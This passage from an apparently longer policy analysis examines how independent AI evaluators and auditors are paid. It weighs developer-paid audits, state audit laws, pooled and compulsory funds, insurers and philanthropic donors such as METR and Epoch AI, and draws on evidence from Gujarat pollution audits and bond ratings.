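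On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a narrow contract with no firm end date. Four weeks is also little time to negotiate, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so companies without an evaluator may turn to large consultancies that can start immediately.

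### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further than the accord. SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, covering their assessments of catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe the auditors only as qualified professionals and mention no state body to assign them or public money to pay them, which suggests that developers would choose and pay their own auditors.

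An audit requirement of this kind ensures that developers are audited, but it also changes what they want from an auditor. A developer that volunteers for an audit usually wants a respected auditor to help it win trust, but one that has to buy an audit every year may prefer the cheapest or least troublesome firm that satisfies the law.

California has instead addressed the evaluators' qualifications. Under SB 813, which became law in September 2026, an organisation can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use a designated organisation or have an evaluation at all. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills, which place little burden on them.

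Designation can keep out plainly unsuitable evaluators, but a developer can still pick the most lenient evaluator on the list or, because evaluation is voluntary, hire no one. Connecticut's pilot scheme takes the choice of evaluator away from developers, because the state selects up to five organisations to assess AI systems. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

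### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had a system much like the one Illinois seems to be building. Certain factories had to choose and pay private auditors, who visited during the year, measured the factories' pollution and sent reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with the regulator.

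The researchers studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random for the new system and left the others with the old one. In the new system, they randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers revisited some factories soon after the audit to repeat the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended partly on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

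Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Back-checks found that the true figure was 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which honest measurement would not produce. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the true level exceeded it.

The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Accurate reports evidently gave factories a reason to pollute less, probably because the factories expected the regulator to act on serious violations.

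The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. The random assignment, the back-checks and the accuracy bonus could each have made auditors more honest. So could the flat fee, which was higher than the usual price and enough to cover a careful audit. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the rules changed their behaviour rather than that the researchers had recruited more honest people.

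It is also uncertain how well the result applies to AI. An engineer can repeat a smoke measurement in a few hours, and a second AI evaluator can rerun a hacking test on the same model, but checking a judgement about whether a company takes safety seriously would be much harder. Gujarat's audit market was also unusually bad, with low prices and widespread false readings, and there is no evidence of anything similar among AI evaluators. Similar reforms could well have a smaller effect in AI.

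### Credit ratings and company audits

Bond ratings provide a cleaner test of the effect of payment alone. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

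The increase in ratings came mainly in riskier bonds and in those likely to bring higher fees. This fits a conflict of interest better than the other possible explanation, that issuers might have given more information to an agency they were paying, which could have justified better ratings. The study cannot separate the effect of issuers paying the agency from the effect of issuers choosing it, because an issuer that pays for a rating also decides whether to order another one.

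By the 2000s banks were paying the rating agencies much larger sums to rate bundles of mortgages. The US commission that investigated the financial crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and later downgraded 83% of them. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 complex bundles of debt and found that a leading agency often made adjustments beyond its main model, usually in ways that gave more of the bundle a top rating. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country, so payment was not the only cause of the failure.

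Research on financial auditors shows that they can be biased toward a client even when they have no money at stake. In 2002, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment with 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and half imagined that an outside investor had. Both groups reviewed the same accounts, but the first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with accounting rules. The client was imaginary, so fear of losing business cannot explain the difference.

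Studies of real audits have produced less consistent results. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors that earned large consulting fees from struggling companies were not significantly less likely to warn that those companies might fail. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and damaged reputations outweighed the attraction of the fees.

### The case for paying directly

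Speed is the most obvious advantage of direct payment. When models change every few months, a flawed evaluation now can be more useful than a better one next year. Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture six days after promising embedded evaluators, and OpenAI signed with four organisations in about nine weeks. An American official who asks for extra public money may wait sixteen months for it.

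Developers also have enough money to expand the small profession of AI evaluation. Accenture employs about 799,000 people and can move specialists between projects, which METR cannot. Vals AI, which sells tests of how well models do professional work, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Brundage and colleagues want a private auditing industry partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for expertise and quick action, but they also call for research into other ways of paying for audits.

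A developer often has its own reasons to want an accurate evaluation. It loses money if its model leaks customers' data or attacks someone else's software, so it wants a contractor to find such flaws before they become public. Paying evaluators directly works well for this purpose, but less well for reassuring the public, because the developer then benefits from a favorable report whether or not it is accurate.

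Defenders also argue that fear of being caught keeps evaluators honest. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after its audits missed the fraud at the energy company Enron. The threat of collapse is a strong deterrent, but only if the public can see a failure and trace it to the auditor. An AI developer may release several new models before anyone discovers that the evaluator was wrong about an old one.

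The threat of lawsuits can be a weak deterrent, as it was for the rating agencies. In 2015, Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims over ratings it had issued at least seven years earlier, before the 2008 financial crisis. It is still one of the three agencies that dominate the market. Lawsuits would frighten a small evaluator more, but a nonprofit with few assets could not pay for the harm from a large disaster. Shavell's argument that companies ignore harm beyond what they own therefore applies to evaluators too.

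### Bans, rotation and appointment by a regulator

Governments could let developers keep paying their evaluators directly but try to remove the worst incentives. After Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. DeFond and colleagues' result suggests that such fees do less damage than people suppose, but the ban is easy to justify when the other business is far bigger than the audit. In AI, a similar ban would stop Accenture from evaluating Anthropic, and would probably stop most large consultancies from evaluating any developer whose models they sell or help clients use, so few sizeable organisations would remain eligible.

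Rotation limits how long an evaluator can keep a client. Since 2016, European Union law has generally required large public companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions. China rotates the individual partners who sign audits, and Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors there corrected more errors in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. People seem to be more careful when they expect someone new to look at their work.

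AI evaluators would need much shorter terms, perhaps two years, and each new team would spend part of its term learning the developer's systems. Rotation also works less well in a market with so few customers, because an evaluator that has to leave Anthropic will probably look for work at OpenAI or Google, which will have read its reports. If an outside body assigned the next client, the evaluator wouldn't have to worry that its reports would hurt its chances of being hired.

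Britain's "skilled person" reviews of financial firms already allow something similar. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority sets the questions for a reviewer, usually a consultancy or law firm. The authority can let the firm under review nominate the reviewer, subject to approval. Since 2013, it has also been able to appoint and contract with the reviewer itself and recover the cost from the firm. The report goes to the authority, and the firm has to cooperate.

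Under this rule, firms sometimes pay for reviews that criticize them harshly. In 2014 the authority had the consultancy Promontory examine how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The bank paid for the review, which found widespread mistreatment. But the authority published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018. Even when a firm does not choose its reviewer, others may not get to see the findings.

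The earlier example shows why having a regulator appoint reviewers works best when reviewers are also barred from doing other business with the developer. Suppose the regulator drops a reviewer after only 5% of harsh reports, but the developer can still cancel its other business with the reviewer as before.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of a harsh report | Chance of exposure needed to deter softening |
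|---|---|---|
| Developer hires, no other business | $2.4 million | 24% |
| Developer hires, $50 million of other business | $17.4 million | Even 100% is too low |
| Regulator appoints, no other business | $0.4 million | 4% |
| Regulator appoints, $50 million of other business | $15.4 million | Even 100% is too low |

A state could build such a system by combining existing laws from different places. It could require audits, as Illinois does, and keep a list of approved evaluators, as California plans to. An official could then assign each developer an evaluator from the list, and the developer would still pay. Pooled funding would go further, because developers would give up control of the money before anyone chose an evaluator. In either case, the official would need enough expertise to ask good questions and enough independence to publish unwelcome answers. CAISI did not have enough of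 either in 2026.

The Gujarat experiment gives a strong reason to include back-checks, although it did not test this exact combination, since its factories neither chose nor paid their auditors. Having a second team repeat one evaluation in five would add at most about a fifth to the cost, and an evaluator that did not know which ones would be repeated would have reason to do them all carefully.

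## Pooled funds and insurers that pay evaluators

A pooled fund collects money from several payers and hires evaluators whom the payers do not choose. Developers must contribute regardless of what the evaluators find, so no developer can give an evaluator more work for a mild report or cancel its contract for a harsh one. The evaluator in the earlier example expected to lose $2.4 million by reporting honestly, because the developer might drop it. That expected loss falls to zero if an administrator assigns the work without regard to past verdicts and the evaluator has no other business with the developer.

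Developers' contributions have to follow a fixed rule, because a developer that decides each year how much to give can still punish evaluators, though more slowly. The administrator also has to pay for finished work whatever the result. But a developer could then withhold access so that the evaluator never finishes. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report insufficient evidence as a valid finding. If the contract pays for that report like any other, the evaluator still gets paid when a developer withholds access.

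### A share of capital spending

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI (mostly data centres and chips) into a common fund. The top companies were then each spending $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have owed about $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compared this to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500 share index.

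Spending has since grown enormously. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists what four companies expected in October to spend in 2026. At 0.05%, they would owe the following:

| Company | Capital spending in 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $98–103 million |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $68–73 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
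| Total | $720–740 billion | $360–370 million |

These are upper limits, because the totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But even if only half the spending counted, the four companies would owe at least $180 million a year, more than twice the Institute for Progress's $84 million estimate for a fully equipped CAISI. A rate of about 0.012% on the full totals would cover that budget.

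The choice of capital spending as the base is a bigger problem than the rate. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so their capital spending understates how much they use. The fund would charge Amazon for data centres that Anthropic's models run on. Adding rent to the base would bring in both developers, but the fund would then charge for the same data centre twice, once when Amazon builds it and again when Anthropic rents it.

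The fund's income would also rise and fall with construction, regardless of how much testing the models needed. Between January and October the four companies' combined forecast rose from at least $640 billion to at least $720 billion, which would have added $40 million to the fund. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, which would have cost the fund $2.5 million.

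Under this plan, an independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would choose evaluators with good security and a record of finding ways to make models misbehave, and it would rotate those that worked with a single company. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. But companies would contribute voluntarily and could leave, so it is hard to see what sanction would hurt them.

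### A compulsory fund with five accounts

Kalkar and colleagues would have the law compel payment. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and the administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- planned evaluations
- a protected reserve for repeating tests, retesting models and responding to incidents
- grants for training, shared methods and new evaluators
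- public reports that combine findings from many evaluations
- administration, security, appeals and financial audits

The reserve is the best idea in the plan. The administrator releases its money when documented evidence of risk meets set conditions, and neither the companies that paid nor the original evaluator can veto the work. Kalkar and colleagues do not suggest how large each account should be. An $84 million fund that put a tenth into its reserve would have $8.4 million there, enough for about 18 investigations like AISI's research into Mythos 5, at the earlier estimate of $460,000 each.

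Evaluators would bid for planned work by describing what they would test and how. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms, would oversee the selection. The administrator would first reject bidders that lack the necessary expertise, staff or security, and only then compare prices. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not name a replacement. As with government tenders, the administrator would need to hold these competitions before new models arrive.

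The evaluator would receive its fee in stages, for instance when it finished collecting data, when it handed over evidence that others could inspect and when it submitted its final assessment. The administrator would not see the findings. A separate oversight body would review the quality of the work, and its reviews would influence which evaluator got the next job.

Evaluators would earn nothing extra for finding more failures. That is sensible because a bounty would reward exaggeration, but paying only for completion can reward doing the minimum. The reformed audits in Gujarat addressed this by paying auditors more when their readings matched a second team's. The protected reserve could pay for similar checks on AI evaluators.

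| | Koivula and Tlaie | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies pay? | No | Yes, by law |
| Who runs the fund? | A nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society | An administrator that neither companies nor evaluators govern |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The fund | The administrator, under published rules |
| Can a company block work? | Not directly, but it can stop paying | No, though it can object to an unsuitable evaluator |

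The compulsory fund is better protected, but it needs a legislature to act and several new institutions to administer it. Developers could start the voluntary one within months. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Garcia and Siegel Singh, combines parts of both. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to jobs, but companies would choose whether to pay the fees. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the work partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. Their plan would keep participating developers from choosing lenient auditors, but a developer that wanted one could decline to join.

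Little evidence supports any of these designs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered pooled funds, insurers, levies and payments from business customers, but declined to recommend any of them until researchers knew more. By August, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Brundage was suggesting pooled industry funding as a way to pay for audits on a large scale.

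### The AI Safety Fund

The closest existing arrangement is the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund has received more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors: Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund at first.

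The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the second, it received more than 100 proposals and awarded a total of more than $5 million to 11 recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported these grants in December 2025, about a year after the fund asked for proposals. The recipients included Apollo Research and Faculty, which now leads Accenture's work at Anthropic. The fund also helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes as a way to find out whether models could help people do dangerous work with viruses.

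In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, took over the fund. The Forum now manages money for independent research on such models. The separation between payers and administrator lasted less than two years and ended without any developer having to undermine it. A pool's founding rules should therefore specify who takes over if the administrator closes.

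The Forum plans to spend the fund's remaining money on narrow research projects. The fund was useful, but it gives grants and does not assign evaluators to developers' models, so its record is little evidence of whether developers would accept an evaluator they had not chosen. It is also very small, since four companies paying 0.05% of their capital spending would contribute as much in about ten days as the fund has raised in three years.

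### Meta, car makers and clothing brands

Meta cannot take back the money it has put into the trust behind its Oversight Board. The Oversight Board says the trust can spend the money only on the board's work. With that protection, the board sharply criticised Meta in April 2025 for "hastily" ending its American fact-checking programme, according to CNA's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*.

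A year later Meta considered ending its support altogether, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. It decided to continue, but with a much smaller payment than before. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* lists $130 million at the start, $150 million in 2022, at least $30 million a year for three years from 2024, and then $13 million in 2026. Social Media Today attributes Meta's doubts to changing priorities rather than to the board's criticism. Still, board members know that one company decides whether their work continues. An AI fund could reduce this risk by collecting contributions two years ahead, leaving time to replace a company that quit.

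The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's motor vehicle makers fund it jointly, and that separate research and review committees work independently of both. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two major studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry groups had disputed the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed their findings.

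Joint funding suits the institute because its sponsors may want different answers. A regulator may hope for evidence that supports strict limits and a car maker for evidence against them, so both can see the value of neutral research. AI developers would all prefer mild reports about their own models, so a fund with only their money would lack this balance. Some public money would help, but evaluations of sponsors' own models would still be more awkward for them than research on pollution that every car maker's products cause.

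Clothing brands created the first version of the International Accord in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Brands join voluntarily, but trade unions can enforce a signatory's obligations through arbitration. The brands pay for inspections of their suppliers' factories, so a bad result threatens the factory more than the brand. In AI, the equivalent would be banks and hospitals paying to test the models they buy. A voluntary pool can also split an industry, as happened when Walmart, Gap and other North American companies formed a separate alliance without unions as signatories.

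### Why insurers want accurate tests

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone. Koivula and Tlaie write that more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which was the beginning of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations.

An insurer that pays for tests has a financial reason to want accurate results. Suppose a developer buys $100 million of cover for a year, and the true chance of a full claim is 2%. The insurer should expect to pay $2 million. If a lenient evaluator puts the chance at 0.5%, the insurer will set its premium for an expected loss of $0.5 million and lose an average of $1.5 million a year. An overly harsh evaluator also costs the insurer money, because a rival with a better estimate will offer the developer a lower price.

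This motive is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose the model also has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. Society's expected loss is $10 million a year, but the insurer never pays more than $100 million, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. A test that led the developer to remove the danger would be worth a hundred times as much to society as to the insurer.

Many small losses can also arrive together. An insurer with $1 billion in assets might cover 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. It would expect to pay $100 million a year, and if the claims are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million. But if all the businesses use the same model and a single flaw triggers all their claims at once, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owe $10 billion in the other, which would bankrupt it. A prudent insurer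 will exclude that kind of loss, and then it has no reason to pay anyone to test for it.

Koivula and Tlaie argue that insurance will work only alongside strong liability laws. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. A higher minimum level of cover would help, because raising the limit in the catastrophe example from $100 million to $1 billion would raise the insurer's expected loss tenfold, if an insurer would sell that much cover. But insurers would still have a commercial reason to keep test results secret from their rivals, and therefore from the public.

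Insurance-linked testing already exists for AI agents in ordinary business use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tests agents against thousands of hostile scenarios, repeats the tests every quarter and issues certificates. The audit firm Schellman (2026) announced that it would collect separate evidence for the scheme. AIUC has good reason to be strict if it bears the losses when a certified agent fails, but if it mainly sells certificates, it gains by passing more customers.

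Some advocates of insurance have a stake in it. Two of Brundage's co-authors work at AIUC, which also helps fund Brundage's nonprofit, AVERI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Their argument is still sound for common, limited losses, but it needs stronger evidence before anyone relies on it for dangerous capabilities.

### Companies that decline to join

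A developer that stays out of a voluntary pool saves its contribution and can still hire a more lenient evaluator. The developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay out. If each developer contributed 0.05% of its capital spending, Amazon's absence alone would reduce the fund's income by about 30%.

The White House accord of September 2026 lets each developer pick its own auditor and carries no penalties, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes. This makes staying out of a pool easier to defend, because a developer can still say that outsiders check its work.

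Developers that refuse to join a pooled fund could lose large customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, and a government could go further by accepting only audits that a pooled fund had assigned. A developer that didn't want government contracts could still refuse, so only a law could make the pool universal.

### Competition law

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, especially agreements to set prices or shut out other businesses. American courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint project against the harm to competition, and would probably look favorably on developers sharing the cost of safety tests. Some terms would be riskier. If developers agreed on a maximum fee for evaluators, they would be fixing the price of testing. If they agreed not to release models until the fund had cleared them, a court might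 treat that as limiting supply. Contributions based on spending could also reveal a private company's plans to its rivals, so only the administrator should see the figures.

Koivula and Tlaie expect an independent nonprofit to ease these concerns, but nonprofits can still be liable under competition law. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held one liable, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Volunteers on its boiler committee, one of whom worked for a manufacturer, had helped produce a letter that cast doubt on the safety of a competitor's device. An AI fund would run the same risk if OpenAI's staff could shape a test to make Google's model look dangerous.

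Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on requests for bids but not vote on who wins. A law requiring companies to contribute would remove much of the remaining legal risk, because they would be obeying a statute instead of making a private agreement.

### Control of the board and the administrator

Developers that pay into a pooled fund can regain control of their money through seats on its board. Suppose they appoint three of the nine directors. Those three would need two allies to block a budget that requires five votes, but they could block one that requires seven on their own, so a voting rule that seems cautious can give the companies a veto. Keeping developers off the board, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, is safer, and the fund can still ask their engineers for advice.

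The administrator could also become too close to the industry without the board's influence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluators already share staff and funders with one another and with the industry. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the nonprofit Guidelight and previously advised OpenAI and worked for a philanthropic organisation. Such careers do not show that anyone has softened a report, but an administrator recruited from the same small circle might share its assumptions about which risks deserve testing. Evaluators would find it hard to challenge the administrator because it pays them, and because a pool replaces several possible clients with one, an evaluator the administrator dislikes may have nowhere else to go.

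Fixed terms and rules against deciding cases that involve a former employer would help. So would using several evaluators on the same developer and publishing their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) recommends. The administrator should also publish its reasons for each assignment, because an annual audit of the fund's accounts could easily miss that the most dangerous models were repeatedly assigned to the most lenient evaluators.

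## Donations from foundations and individuals

Donors pay for much of the AI monitoring that governments and developers do not fund. Donations can arrive faster than government appropriations, and they do not make an evaluator a contractor of the company it tests. But donors can stop giving at any time, and some have a financial interest in the success of AI developers.

### METR's income

METR accepts no money from AI companies, so gifts have to cover nearly all its costs. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The money will pay for work including studies of what models can do unaided, risk assessments and incident investigations. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced METR's first grant on an institutional scale, about $17 million from a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation.

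Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the $71 million to get "annualized" commitments of $142 million. This probably overstates METR's income, because donors often spread a commitment over several years and may promise less in the next six months. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 per employee, METR's staff of fewer than 50 would cost up to $17.5 million a year, and $71 million would last about four years, or two at twice that rate. The higher rate may be more accurate, because METR competes with developers for staff and their rapidly rising pay limits its recruiting, as its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an appeal for donations.

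METR names many of its supporters but not how much they gave. The named supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. AISI is also listed, so some of METR's support comes from British taxpayers. A contract with the EU AI Office brings in a little more public money. Other gifts come through pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine money from several donors.

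Without knowing how much each donor gives, nobody outside METR can tell whether it depends on one donor or many. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its confidentiality policy covers funding as well as developers' secrets and sorts both into six levels, only the lowest of which is public.

METR refuses gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*. Barnes wrote earlier that METR was open to gifts from such employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The new rule is a clear improvement, but its wording does not cover former employees or outside investors, who may own just as many shares. METR promises to reduce other conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

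### Epoch AI and its largest donor

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds tests of mathematical ability, is more open about amounts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with its date. Added up by year, they come to:

| Year | Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.0 million | None | 100% |
| 2023 | $7.1 million | $0.1 million | 99% |
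| 2024 | $4.1 million | $0.1 million | 98% |
| 2025 | $8.6 million | $1.4 million | 86% |
| 2026 | $26.1 million | $0.6 million | 98% |
| Total | $47.8 million | $2.2 million | 96% |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grant-making organisation. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away. The table leaves out small gifts, a Schmidt Sciences grant with no published amount, and fees from clients such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is below 96%. Even so, the other listed donors' combined gifts since 2022 would pay about six people for one year at the Institute for Progress's rate.

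Coefficient does not depend on Epoch in the same way. It is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), and Epoch's grants are about 1.3% of that. If Coefficient stopped funding Epoch, Epoch would probably have to lay off most of its staff. Epoch looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners, which protects individual publications but does not oblige a donor to renew a grant.

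### Why incident databases get less

Incident databases work on a much smaller scale. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, and AIAAIC depends heavily on two people. If both drew the full $350,000, they would cost $700,000 a year, or about 1% of what METR raised in six months. The Loss of Control Observatory is one project at a think tank that also works on other risks.

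Staff numbers are only a rough guide to income, but they differ so much that donors almost certainly give less to incident collection than to capability testing. Some of METR's $71 million will go towards investigating incidents, but that work examines a few serious cases in depth and cannot replace a catalogue of thousands.

Donors may prefer testing because a test of a new model produces a finding with a date and often a headline. A database becomes valuable when its staff do the same work every year, and a donor who likes to start new things has little reason to pay for the tenth year. The expert teams who detect deepfakes do similar work and have the same trouble. One practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that these teams are "hanging on by a thread", although many organisations rely on them.

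This gap would be cheap to close. A grant of $2 million a year would pay for five or six specialists, even at American government rates, and is a thousandth of what Coefficient expects to give away in 2026. The grant would do the most good if it were committed for five years or more.

### The case for a monitor funded by donors

Bollinger and colleagues want philanthropic foundations to be the main source of money for their proposed international monitor, which they expect to need about $50 million at first. They argue that foundations have already paid for highly technical safety organisations, can plan beyond the next election, and have no national interest in overlooking domestic AI systems while examining foreign ones. White House officials could also order the US government's CAISI to stop publishing, but they could not give that order to METR, a nonprofit.

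Unrestricted gifts also let an evaluator act before anyone has negotiated a contract. In July 2026, METR could send staff to investigate OpenAI's agents without charging for the work because donors had already paid the staff's salaries.

Bollinger and colleagues admit that the model has serious weaknesses. Nobody elects a foundation, so the monitor would answer to a few wealthy people. Donors in AI safety tend to hold particular views about which dangers matter and how soon they will arrive, and those views could influence what the monitor looks for. An organisation that worries mainly about AI escaping human control might, for example, give less attention to faulty welfare decisions that already harm people. Public consultation on priorities would help, but donors could still refuse to fund what the public asked for.

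Donors can also change their priorities faster than governments do, and they can lose their fortunes. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which had accepted $1.25 million from the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX collapsed amid fraud in November 2022, the centre decided to return the money because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

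Most AI safety donors are in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain. Bollinger and colleagues expect a monitor that relies on these donors to concentrate on the risks and institutions they know best. Money from elsewhere may come with different conditions, for instance if it comes from foundations close to Gulf governments or linked to Chinese technology companies. Bollinger and colleagues therefore want donors from several regions, and some money that governments provide jointly through international bodies.

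### What a limit on each donor would do

Bollinger and colleagues also call for an explicit maximum on the share of funding that any one donor or region may provide, and for a governing body able to enforce it. The effect depends on how much the other donors give. If they give O and the maximum share is c, the largest donor can give no more than

L = c × O ÷ (1 − c)

Epoch's other listed donors have given $2.2 million since 2022, so under a 25% limit Coefficient could have given only about $0.7 million, instead of $47.8 million. Epoch would have been less dependent on Coefficient, but tiny. A limit works only where several large donors are willing to give. A new $50 million monitor with a 20% limit would need at least five donors giving up to $10 million each, and a limit on regions would require some of them to be outside the United States.

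Paying several years' funding in advance, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, may protect a monitor better. An endowment would last longer still, but it is expensive. A monitor that spends 4% of its endowment a year would need $250 million to have $10 million annually. But a monitor with guaranteed money can keep doing poor work, so the grant should require regular outside reviews.

Company money can also reach a monitor indirectly, through an intermediary foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends gifts to charities). Bollinger and colleagues would treat this money with as much caution as a direct payment. This route is likely to become more important. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity and that a share sale and a planned stock market listing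 are turning that wealth into cash. The essay raises the question of what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organisations that oversee it. Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic's executives, according to Semafor. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026.

METR's ban may not cover money from AI developers' staff that reaches it through a foundation. If an Anthropic founder gave to Coefficient, and Coefficient then independently chose to support METR, the grant to METR would arguably not be "by or at the direction of" an employee. METR could close this loophole by asking each foundation what share of its money comes from AI developers' staff and refusing grants from foundations where that share exceeds some limit.

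### Donors who own shares in Anthropic

METR's independence became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026, after Dario Amodei named it as an example of an embedded evaluator. Two days later, Bass (2026) argued in a post on X, which drew nearly five million views, that METR was financially dependent on Anthropic. He wrote that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares and is the main funder of a network of AI safety organisations that includes METR. On this view, METR must avoid harming Anthropic to protect its own funding.

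The Anthropic shareholding is real, though Protos did not verify Bass's wider claims. Protos reports that Forbes valued it at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". That answers a charge of personal greed, but a foundation also benefits when its shares rise, because it has more to give away.

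The link between those shares and METR is harder to establish. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient appears on METR's list of supporters, though the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not go to Coefficient, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. METR does list gifts recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

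METR replied, according to The Straits Times, that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This rebuts Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but it doesn't address the concern about shareholders, who are neither AI companies nor their executives.

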